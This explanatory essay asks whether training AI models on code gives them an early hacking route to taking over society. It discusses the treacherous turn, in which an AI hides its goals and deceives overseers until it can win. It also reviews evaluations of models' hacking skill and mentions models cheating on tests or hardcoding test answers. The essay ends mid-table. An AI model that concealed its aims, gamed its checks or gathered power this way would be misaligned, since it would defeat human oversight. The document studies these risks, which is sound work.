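# Whether training on code gives AI an early digital route to power

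## The claim that AI learns to seize power late, and the objection from code

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems take control of society from humans and keep it. Researchers who worry about one usually picture a system whose goals conflict with its makers' and which hides the conflict for as long as doing so is useful. The danger such a system poses depends on what it can do and on the order in which it gains its abilities. A system that could try to seize power before it could lie well would probably give itself away, while one that learned to lie well first could hide its goals until it was strong.

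According to one argument, AI systems will learn to deceive early and to seize power late. Current systems learn largely from human writing, which is full of lies but describes few successful seizures of power. Seizing power also seems to require soldiers, factories and organisations, which a computer program does not have. One objection is that AI models read a great deal of computer code, and developers train them hard on software work. They might therefore learn to break into computers and control them long before they could run an army, and gain power that way.

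### Three abilities

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress who later worked at OpenAI, drew the distinction behind the argument in a comment on *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a 2020 essay by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger expected the first advanced AI systems to be very similar, perhaps sharing nearly all their parameters (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model behaves). Deceptive systems could then coordinate and turn on humans all at once, too thoroughly for anyone to recover. A commenter replied that this required a sudden jump in ability, from barely being able to deceive anyone to being able to carry out a coordinated betrayal. Kokotajlo thought no jump was necessary.

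Kokotajlo separated three kinds of competence. Takeover competence is the ability to seize lasting control from humans who resist. Deceptive competence is the ability to make people believe falsehoods and keep believing them. Self-assessment is an AI's ability to judge whether an attempt to seize power would succeed now. He concluded that if all three grow smoothly, and deceptive competence and self-assessment arrive before takeover competence, the first takeover attempt should succeed, because AIs will know not to try before they are likely to win.

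Suppose that an AI's chance of successfully seizing power rises from 1 percent to 10, then to 50, then to 90 over four generations of models. An AI that cannot judge its own chances might try at 1 percent, and its makers would catch it and learn from the attempt. If the odds rose the same way but the AI could judge them well and lie well enough to hide its plans, it would wait for 90 percent, and humans would see nothing until then.

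The conclusion depends on the AI being patient as well as skilled. Hubinger described an AI that is unsure of its strength but acts anyway, because a rival AI might move first or its makers may replace it with a system that has other goals. He thought this less likely if the AIs closely resemble one another, since the replacement would probably have much the same goals.

Kokotajlo compared an AI seizing power to a mutiny. A captain who suspects that his crew may rise against him will probably not be warned by a small, failed mutiny, because the sailors have the sense to keep quiet until morale is low enough, they dislike the captain enough, and enough of them know that the others feel the same. These conditions develop gradually, without anyone on board suddenly becoming more able or more disloyal, but the captain still learns of the plot only after he has lost the ship.

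The comparison shows that smooth growth and surprise can go together, but it is weaker evidence of how often they do. Real mutinies have failed because plotters overestimated their support or because someone informed. Those are lapses in self-assessment and deceptive competence, abilities already assumed in the argument. The commenter whom Kokotajlo was answering accepted that the world might never see an AI try to take over and fail. But the commenter argued that humans deceive one another over smaller things all the time without waiting until they can rule the world, and expected the same of AIs. For example, an AI might trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money. Kokotajlo answered that the executive would try to get the money back, or would at least shut the AI down, so an AI with long-range aims has reason to hold off on small thefts too. He allowed that there could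 be exceptions.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the AI version of the sailors' strategy a "treacherous turn", in which an AI switches from cooperation to open defiance once it expects to win. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn*, a reference entry on a forum where much of this debate takes place, explains why an AI might do this. A weak AI gains by trading with humans and by looking friendly, since programmers have less reason to shut down a friendly system or alter its goals. Once it is capable enough to take what it wants and resist shutdown, it no longer needs to look friendly.

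A failed attempt is a bid for power by an AI too weak to succeed. Kokotajlo called such bids "sordid stumbles", and of the hope that they would precede a successful takeover he wrote, "Alas it is not true." The phrase causes some confusion because on LessWrong it refers to a scenario from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He argued in 2016 that an AI with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because a web of lies is hard to maintain. If Goertzel is right, competence at deception is hard to acquire, which is a problem for the argument about order even without the objection from code.

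A warning shot is a visible, harmful but recoverable event that reveals a danger before a catastrophe. Hubinger counts an event only if a deployed model causes obvious harm in the real world, so finding deception in a laboratory test does not qualify. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses the term more broadly, for any unintended power-seeking that people notice and correct in comparatively weak systems, even inside a contained test. A failed attempt to seize power would be an especially alarming warning shot, and whether one ever happens depends partly on the order in which AI gains the relevant abilities.

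### Two reasons to expect takeover competence late

Kokotajlo's conclusion is conditional on takeover competence coming last. The case that it does rests partly on the contents of human text and partly on the demands of the physical world.

Human text contains many lies. Novels, court records, memoirs and old e-mails show people bluffing, flattering and covering up, often along with how the listener reacted, so a model that learns to predict such text gets constant practice in predicting what a listener will believe. Successful seizures of power are rare by comparison. A history of a coup may name the officers and the date but omit most of the small decisions that made it work, and no history records an AI taking control from humans. Later training may make the model even better at deceiving. Carlsmith points out that developers who penalise a model for lying may teach it which lies they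 would detect, and to avoid only those.

A model with few examples of takeovers to study may still be able to judge early on whether its own attempt would succeed, because judging is often easier than doing. A club chess player knows that he would lose to the world champion without being able to play like one. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that the awareness that lets an AI see the benefits of power may be closely related to the awareness that lets it foresee that humans would catch it. If so, the period of open and clumsy power-seeking could be very short, or there might be none.

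Seizing power seems to need physical competence, the ability to build, repair, move and guard things, directly or through robots. Such work is slow. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a company that runs on a human-level AI. Unless the company sells software, its products have to go through a series of physical designs, manufacture from parts that may not be at hand, customer trials, regulatory approval and marketing, while competitors lobby to hold the company back. An AI trying to seize power could skip regulatory approval, but it would still have to build prototypes.

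Carlsmith also notes that an AI may outperform the best individual workers but still fall short of the best human collectives using the best technology, and that the infrastructure for large projects is hard to hide. Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, argues that an AI would not need a body of its own to win.

### The objection as a chain of five links

Both reasons assume a takeover of roughly the kind that humans have carried out. The objection from code drops that assumption. It proposes a digital route, a path to power that runs through control of computers, software and networks, and it has five links:

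1. Code is plentiful in the material from which AI models learn.
2. Developers train models heavily for software work.
3. This training yields skill at hacking.
4. Hacking yields lasting control of computers, copies of the AI, and money.
5. Such control yields power over people and physical systems.

A model is first trained on code during pretraining, the opening stage of training, when it learns to predict large amounts of text and code. The model predicts what comes next in a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts its parameters to make the correct continuation a little more likely. After enough repetitions, it can continue a legal brief or a computer program. Its skills depend heavily on what the passages contain.

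Much of the training for software work comes afterwards, through reinforcement learning. The model tries a task and receives a score, and the procedure strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program computes the score, for example by running tests on the model's code, so nobody has to supply a worked solution. A model can therefore learn a skill by trial and error even if few texts describe it, provided that something can check the result.

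Developers also train models to work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer). The model issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, until it finishes or gives up. Researchers track agents' progress with the time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled person and still be completed by the model at a stated success rate. A 50 percent time horizon of two hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need ten minutes. Long horizons matter here because breaking into a network and staying there can take many steps, each dependent on the ones before.

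Hacking means gaining access to, or control over, computer systems without their owners' permission. Programming skill is thought to lead to hacking skill because someone who can read, write and repair programs can also find the mistakes in them. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo co-wrote in 2025, states in one sentence that the training environments that teach an imagined model, Agent-1, to write code and browse the web by itself also make it a good hacker. Stolen access would then give an AI machines to run copies of itself on, and money to rent more machines. With enough of both, it could pay or blackmail people and operate whatever equipment computers already control.

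The argument works only if every link holds. A model could program superbly but be bad at breaking into computer systems. It could break into a company and lose its access a day later, or hold ten thousand machines for years without getting anyone to obey it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links has a 90 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold. The whole chain then has about a 59 percent chance of holding, or about 33 percent if each link's chance is 80 percent. A broken link would not by itself show that AI learns to seize power late, though, since an AI might find another quick path, such as persuasion.

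"Early" here means before AI has physical competence and before institutions such as governments, banks, power companies and AI developers have prepared, not by a particular date. If AI mastered hacking only after robots already did most factory work, the original argument about order would remain largely intact. AI might also gain very little from mastering hacking while robots were still clumsy if network owners had already spent years fixing security flaws.

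### Hacking in earlier lists of routes to power

The idea that a hostile AI would hack is older than the models that now write code. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) names six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* lists them as intelligence amplification (an AI's improvement of its own intelligence), strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI could use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and to escape human control. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

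Bostrom also thought that one strong skill could produce others, as when an AI good at AI research gives itself social skills. This complicates any claim about the order in which skills appear, since an AI might use an early skill to gain the later ones quickly. In Bostrom's takeover story, hacking doesn't develop before the other skills. Researchers build a "seed" AI, which becomes the main source of its own improvements and perhaps gains every superpower it lacked. It then prepares in secret, pretending to be nice and escaping control if necessary, and finally acts in the open.

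Carlsmith lists eleven factors that could decide whether an AI's bid for power works. One is hacking, which he treats chiefly as a way to gain computing resources, money and automated infrastructure, which are also on the list. More computing resources would let an AI run faster or run more copies of itself, and it could be very hard to eradicate once it had copied itself onto an unknown number of machines. Automated factories, vehicles, drones and electrical grids would be easier for it to control than equipment that needs human labour. Where it did need human labour, it might pay, persuade or threaten people. These steps make up most of the later part of the chain, and Carlsmith described them in April 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT.

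He hedges nearly all of this. An AI that seeks power may not be good at hacking, and if it is, its success depends on how its skills compare with the defences of its time. If it wanted to make computing hardware instead of stealing or renting it, it would need chip factories that cost billions of dollars. He thinks that going from seeking power to getting and keeping it is far from trivial.

Bostrom and Carlsmith each listed skills that would give an AI power, but left open which it would have first. The objection from code adds the claim that hacking would come early, because of what developers train their models on and what they reward.

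## How much code AI models are trained on, and why

Code makes up a minority of language models' pretraining data, usually between 5 and 20 percent where developers publish a figure. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, put the share at 4.5 percent for Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 and 17 percent for its 2024 successor, Llama 3. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, call 10 to 30 percent typical of general-purpose models. They cite no survey for this range, and some recent models fall below it.

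The table adds three open models from *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) and one from SK Telecom, a South Korean company that published its own figures in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Code in pretraining | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.5% | Aryabumi and colleagues |
| Llama 3 | 17% | Aryabumi and colleagues |
| Marin | 6.1% (first phase) | *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* |
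| OLMo 3 | 7.1% (first stage) | *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* |
| SmolLM3 | 12% (first stage) | *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* |
| A.X K2 | 7.7% to 18.8%, depending on the stage | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |

How much code a model is trained on depends partly on what counts as code. In the second stage of A.X K2's training, code made up 18.8 percent of the data when SK Telecom sorted it by source and purpose, but 7.4 percent when the company sorted the same data by language. The difference is presumably prose about programming, such as tutorials and forum answers.

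Even a small share of the training data is a lot of code. Developers count training data in tokens, which are words or word fragments. A.X K2 was trained on 6.4 trillion tokens in its first stage, and 8.6 percent of them, about 550 billion, were code. At ten tokens to a line, a person who read one line every second without sleeping would need about 1,700 years to read it all. New code from human programmers adds little to a model's training data. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chip company NVIDIA collected 173 billion tokens of fresh code from GitHub, the largest public site for sharing programs. That is less than 1 percent of the 20 trillion tokens used in the model's pretraining.

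Most of these figures come from models whose makers are unusually open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 for what they disclose, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about. Companies that let anyone download a model's parameters often still withhold the exact mixture of data it was trained on. European Union law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI at the time of its review.

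The objection from code is mainly about the strongest models, but its first step, that these models are trained on code, is inferred from more open and often weaker ones. The inference seems fairly safe, because leading companies sell their models as programming tools and so have a strong reason to train them on code. Outsiders can't say exactly how much code these companies use.

Developers had other reasons to include code before they sold programming assistants. Aryabumi and colleagues point out that the older models PaLM, Gopher and BLOOM were all trained on some code, although they were not built mainly for programming. Code is more regular than most web pages and contains less rubbish. It may also help a model to use tools. An agent acts on a computer by writing tool calls, which are short structured messages that name a tool and its inputs. They consist largely of braces, colons, quotation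 marks and short names. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) proposes, for small models, that code helps because such sequences are common in code and rare in prose. A model trained on 65 percent code produces them readily, whereas one trained mostly on prose gives each symbol a low probability. If that is right, training on code teaches a model some of what it needs to operate a computer at all, as well as how to program.

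### What code does for other skills

Many developers believe that training on code makes a model better at reasoning in general. If code improved all abilities equally, it would speed up lying, planning and political judgement as much as programming, and would give the digital route no head start. Several research groups have tested this belief by training models that differ only in their training data.

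Aryabumi and colleagues trained 64 models, with either 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent and ordinary text the rest. Scores on programming tests rose linearly with the share of code, starting from zero with no code. Reasoning in ordinary language was best at 25 percent code, 3.4 percent better than with no code. It held up until 75 percent and then deteriorated, and with only code it was 18 percent worse than with none. World knowledge fell as the share of code rose, by 3.4 percent at 25 percent code and by 31 percent at 75 percent.

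The order of training also mattered. Models trained first on code, or on an equal mix of code and text, and then mostly on text did 8 to 9 percent better at reasoning than a model trained only on text.

When the total amount of training data is fixed, adding code means removing text, so a drop in performance may come from the missing text rather than from the code. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, therefore trained models of 374 million parameters in two ways. In the first, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens and made up to 90 percent of it code. In the second, they kept 132 billion tokens of English and added up to 132 billion tokens of code. They trained five models on each mixture, each starting from different random parameters.

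They found gains on tasks whose answers have a formal structure, such as translating English sentences into logical notation. Arithmetic also improved, though when the total amount of training data was fixed, it peaked with code at 40 to 50 percent of the data. The models got worse at rewriting active sentences in the passive, finding the element that related words share, and answering general-knowledge questions, even when code replaced no text. On multiple-choice tasks with a fixed total, the average effect of code was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but code clearly made performance more uneven, helping some tasks a good deal and hurting others.

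Zhao and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had counted two different kinds of material as code. They assembled about 10 trillion tokens and separated standalone programs, stripped of comments, from pages that mix code with explanation. They then trained models with and without the standalone programs, keeping the mixed pages in both cases and replacing the missing programs with other material. A model with 5 billion parameters scored 49 percent on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, when trained with the programs and 25 percent without them. But in the main comparison, the model trained with the programs scored 14 percent lower on mathematics. The researchers concluded that the reasoning gains others had seen probably came from explanations that accompany code.

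The mathematics result is weaker than that figure suggests. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on four smaller models. The average still favoured the models trained without programs, but the gap was narrower in three of the four. The 5-billion-parameter model averaged 45.1 with programs and 46.6 without. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the main model scored 47 percent lower with programs, but all four smaller models scored higher with them.

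Training on code reliably improves programming, while its effect on reasoning depends on the kind of code and what it replaces in the training data. All three groups also found some loss of factual knowledge. This modestly favours the objection, because code seems to improve skill with computers in particular rather than evenly improving everything that a seizure of power might require. I would not put much weight on the lost knowledge, though.

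Models' knowledge fell steeply only when the training mixture contained far more code than developers of general-purpose models report using. Aryabumi and colleagues' largest model is also only about one two-hundredth the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra.

### One round of reinforcement learning on a software task

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists coding and reasoning among the skills that developers improve after pretraining. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* to imitate selected examples, then ran reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on a mix of reasoning, agentic, code, safety, usability and chat tasks. It also trained more than ten specialised models and used them as teachers for the final model.

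Suppose a training task comes from a calendar library, which is code that other programs use to handle dates. A user once reported that the library miscounted the days in leap years, and a programmer fixed the fault and wrote three tests to make sure it stayed fixed. To turn this into a task, an engineer restores the repository (the project's folder of files) to its state before the fix and holds back the three tests, which the old code fails. The engineer then puts everything into a container, a sealed-off software environment that a computer can copy or delete in seconds.

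The model receives the user's report and a terminal. It searches the files, reads the function that counts days, perhaps runs it on a few dates, edits it and declares the job finished. A script then runs the three new tests. It also runs the 400 or so old tests that passed before, because a fix can easily break something else. The attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails.

Many copies of the model attempt the task at once, each in its own container. A model chooses its next token partly at random, so the attempts differ. One copy corrects the leap-year rule, while another edits the wrong function. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts pass. In one common method, the training procedure subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score:

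advantage = score of the attempt − average score of the group

The average here is 0.25, so each successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 and each failed one gets −0.25. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in the successful attempts slightly more likely and those in the failed attempts slightly less likely. After that it moves on to another task.

If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

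This feedback costs little because nobody has to read the model's work. It is fast because tests often finish within minutes and thousands of containers can run at once. It is also consistent, since the same code nearly always gets the same score on the same tests. Much of the training material comes from past bug fixes in public repositories, where programmers have already written the tests.

Training a model to carry out a coup in the same way would require 16 copies of the same country, all starting from the same point. Real political struggles take months or years and happen once. A party leader who wins an election doesn't learn whether the speeches, the economy or a rival's illness decided it, and the next opponent will have watched the campaign too. Factories offer better feedback, because a part either fits or doesn't. But each attempt uses up material and machine time, and a damaged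 robot arm has to be repaired. Engineers can train robots in simulation, though AI's physical skills still lag behind its software skills.

Developers have weaker substitutes for social and political tasks. They can ask people or other models to rate a conversation. NVIDIA released a model for this purpose along with Nemotron 3 Ultra. Developers could also have models negotiate or campaign against one another in simulations. However, a rating measures whether the model satisfied the rater, which is closer to persuasion than to holding power against resistance. A rater who is easy to fool will also reward a model for fooling them. Such training may therefore bring deceptive competence early, as predicted in the original argument, while improving takeover competence much less.

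The share of this later training that goes to software is harder to establish than the share of code in pretraining. NVIDIA's list of six kinds of task includes code and agentic work, but it doesn't give the share of each. Wan and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning is shifting attention away from pretraining on internet text. If software tasks are a large part of reinforcement learning, the share of code in pretraining understates how much software training a model gets.

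### From quantity to skill

Programming skill depends on the kind of code and the size of the model as well as the quantity of code, so quantity alone doesn't establish the early skill that the objection infers from it. In another experiment, Aryabumi and colleagues started with a model trained only on code from the web and replaced a tenth of its training data with artificially generated Python problems that had passed formal verification. Its programming scores rose by about 45 percent, although the total amount of code stayed the same. Replacing a fifth of the code with web-page markup and similar formats lowered the scores by 16 percent, partly because the tests were in Python. With the same data, a model with 2.8 billion parameters scored about two and a half times as high on programming as one with 470 million.

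In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), a group of German research institutions described Soofi S, a model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Before any reinforcement learning, it had the best average programming scores among the 16 open models that its makers compared. They saved much of their better training material, including code and mathematics, for a second phase of training.

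A shortage of text on a subject may also be temporary, because developers can collect or generate more. NVIDIA gathered and generated legal material, including millions of case summaries, and trained a partly finished smaller model on a mixture that contained it. The model's average score on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. A developer who wanted a model to know more about coups or factory management could try the same thing. However, more text can make up for missing knowledge more easily than for missing practice. Many LegalBench tasks involve classifying a clause or a paragraph, and being good at that doesn't guarantee that a lawyer will win in court.

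Scores on programming tests can also rise because the training has come to resemble the test. NVIDIA generated practice questions modelled on the training portions of many public benchmarks, leaving out the questions reserved for testing. The average programming score rose from 73.2 to 75.1, and the score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9. These gains may reflect both real ability and familiarity with the format. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports.

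Time horizons for software work avoid some of this by relating a model's success to human working time, but researchers still need tasks they can score reliably. Such tasks usually come with clear instructions and everything needed to finish them, while a day's work in a company often depends on a conversation from last month or a decision nobody wrote down. A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for a long project. A model that had to complete ten such tasks in a row, with no second tries, would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Its odds would be far better if it could check each result and try again, as tests allow a programmer to do.

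Automatic checks miss a good deal of engineering. A model could pass the three leap-year tests by writing in the correct answers for the dates they use, and the library would still get other years wrong. Better tests would catch this, but it is harder to test whether the next programmer will understand the code or whether the company should have built the feature at all. A bank that will rely on a program for twenty years needs the qualities that tests miss, but someone who needs a script to work once, on one machine, can mostly do without them.

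## How programming skill turns into hacking skill

Programmers looking for bugs to fix and hackers looking for bugs they can use to break in do much the same work. Both read a program, guess where it will behave in ways its author didn't intend, and run it to test the guess.

The calendar library that miscounts the days in leap years does little harm if a newspaper uses it to decide when subscriptions expire, because a few readers just get a free day. But an office building might use the same library to decide when contractors' door passes expire. Anyone who knew about the fault could then plan to walk in on a day when the pass should no longer work. In the building, the fault is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what a system's owner meant to prevent, even though the library's code is the same in both cases.

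Programmers mostly care about what ordinary users will do, whereas hackers look for an odd case that no ordinary user would produce. But good programmers think about odd cases too, and a model that trains on software repair practices this whenever a test catches something the model overlooked.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this work being done by Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container without internet access and asked the model to find a security vulnerability. Typically it read the code, guessed what might be wrong, ran the program to check, and reported either a flaw or that it had found none. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, and a final copy judged whether the reported flaws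 were real and important. Apart from the request, the model's routine was very close to the one for fixing the leap-year bug.

One of the flaws was in FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on. The flaw came from an assumption made in 2003 that no normal video would violate, and it became a vulnerability when programmers reorganised the code in 2010. Human reviewers had missed it since then, and so had fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program millions of random files and wait for it to crash. A fuzzer doesn't need to understand the code, but it is unlikely to hit a very rare case, and a reader who asks what the programmer took for granted has a better chance of finding one.

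### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

To break into a system, a hacker needs both a flaw and an exploit, which is a way of using the flaw to gain access or control. Some flaws are hard to exploit, as Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills, and AI models do seem to have acquired them at different times.

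Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding and repairing flaws but nearly always failed to exploit them by itself. When Anthropic's researchers had it try to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 in a repeat of the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find and exploit serious flaws overnight and had complete, working exploits by morning.

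Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence for a leap in finding flaws was weaker. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than their 2025 level, and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic had just offered selected organisations up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the increase may have come largely from searching harder.

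The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. Those tools were probably already good at finding flaws, which would leave little for a better model to find in curl.

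This sequence fits the idea that hacking skill grows out of programming skill, but with a delay. Models could read and repair software well for some time before they could reliably exploit the flaws they found. A developer who tracked only a model's programming scores in early 2026 would have had little warning of how quickly hacking skill would catch up.

### By-product or deliberate training

If hacking skill comes only from deliberate training, AI companies can choose not to teach it. If it comes with general programming ability, a company that wants to sell a good programming assistant will end up with one that is also good at hacking.

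Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview supports the second possibility. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and attributed them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They added that the same improvements make the model better at both repairing and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Outsiders can't check this claim, and it is narrower than it may sound, because a model can learn about security without any training meant to teach hacking. Public code contains many fixes for old vulnerabilities, often with a note on what was wrong, and programmers write a lot about security. If a developer builds training tasks from past bug fixes, some of the bugs will probably be security flaws. A model that was "not explicitly trained" to hack may therefore still have had a lot of relevant practice. This hardly matters for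 the objection from code, though, because the practice would still have come from ordinary software training.

In February 2026, OpenAI released a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fast Company Middle East, it was the first model the company had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. If direct training were the main source of hacking skill, one might expect GPT-5.3-Codex to be much better at hacking than the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex.

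OpenAI's own tests found little improvement in hacking between GPT-5.3-Codex and its predecessor. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the two models performed equally well on professional capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting real flaws in web applications, the new model scored 90 percent and its predecessor 87. *Model Evaluation*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to its predecessors. It did not complete any of Irregular's long attack scenarios. It often identified a plausible way in, then lost track of the attack over several stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption turned out to be wrong.

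Comparing the two companies' models can't settle the question, because they differ in many ways besides security training. OpenAI trained its model to identify flaws, while most of these tests also require exploiting them. GPT-5.2-Codex had also already scored high enough on CVE-Bench to leave little room for improvement. Even so, hacking skill improved more in the model whose makers say they did not aim for it.

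Deliberate training could still add to whatever hacking skill emerges by itself. Much of hacking can be checked as quickly and easily as the leap-year task. A program can check whether the model retrieved the hidden text, and Carlini and colleagues used an automatic tool that reliably distinguishes real memory errors from imagined ones. A developer, or anyone able to continue training an open-weight model, could use such checks as training rewards.

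### What OpenAI means by High

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding which safeguards a model needs. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

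OpenAI could no longer rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could do either, because it was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its main hacking tests. OpenAI did not claim that the model definitely could. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short only on consistency, which matters because an attacker who fails often is more likely to attract attention. The label therefore changed even though measured skill had changed only slightly.

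The company also says that excelling on all three tests is necessary but not sufficient for the High level. Capture-the-flag challenges have pre-scripted solutions and test skills in isolation. CVE-Bench covers only web applications. OpenAI's simulated networks had no defenders or monitoring that could interrupt an attack, and they had less clutter than real networks.

### How quickly hacking skill has grown

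The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks their time horizons on hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) measures these horizons at a success rate of 80 percent instead of the usual 50. At that rate, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes on tasks like those in AISI's collection.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied.

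A horizon that started at 16 minutes and doubled every 4.7 months would take a little over two years to reach 12 hours, the length of AISI's longest task. Mythos Preview, announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5, succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. AISI could not say whether the two models marked a faster trend or a one-time jump.

The estimates are rough, particularly for long tasks. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Six long tasks are also too few to show how a model's reliability falls as tasks get longer. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare older and newer models, which understates what the newer ones can do. Without the limit, the newer models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

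Programming ability has grown at a similar rate. Using results published by METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. The similar rates would make sense if hacking skill came largely from programming skill, but a third factor could be driving both. For example, a model that gets better at keeping track of a long job will improve at every task with many steps, including repairing websites and breaking into them.

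AISI has also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that cheats may reach the goal without using the skill the test is meant to measure, so researchers need to look at how a model succeeded as well as how often.

### The Last Ones

A cyber range is closer to a real break-in than a set of separate puzzles, because the model has to connect many steps across several machines. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish them. The range contains deliberate weaknesses, and the model starts with access to the network.

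Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole sequence. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the model did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

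In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range focused on the computers that run industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the part of that range made up of ordinary office computers, so its failure was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems.

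The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The institute then began building harder ranges.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the hardest of these so far, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separately administered parts for corporate work, management and research. Its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and automated security software on individual machines.

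AISI put a path in The Last Ones, so a model that looks hard enough will find it. Nobody planted a way into Zero Energy, and AISI did not know of one. The models' only instruction there was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section.

The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute published the results on December 1, 2026. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives the median times and costs.

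| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
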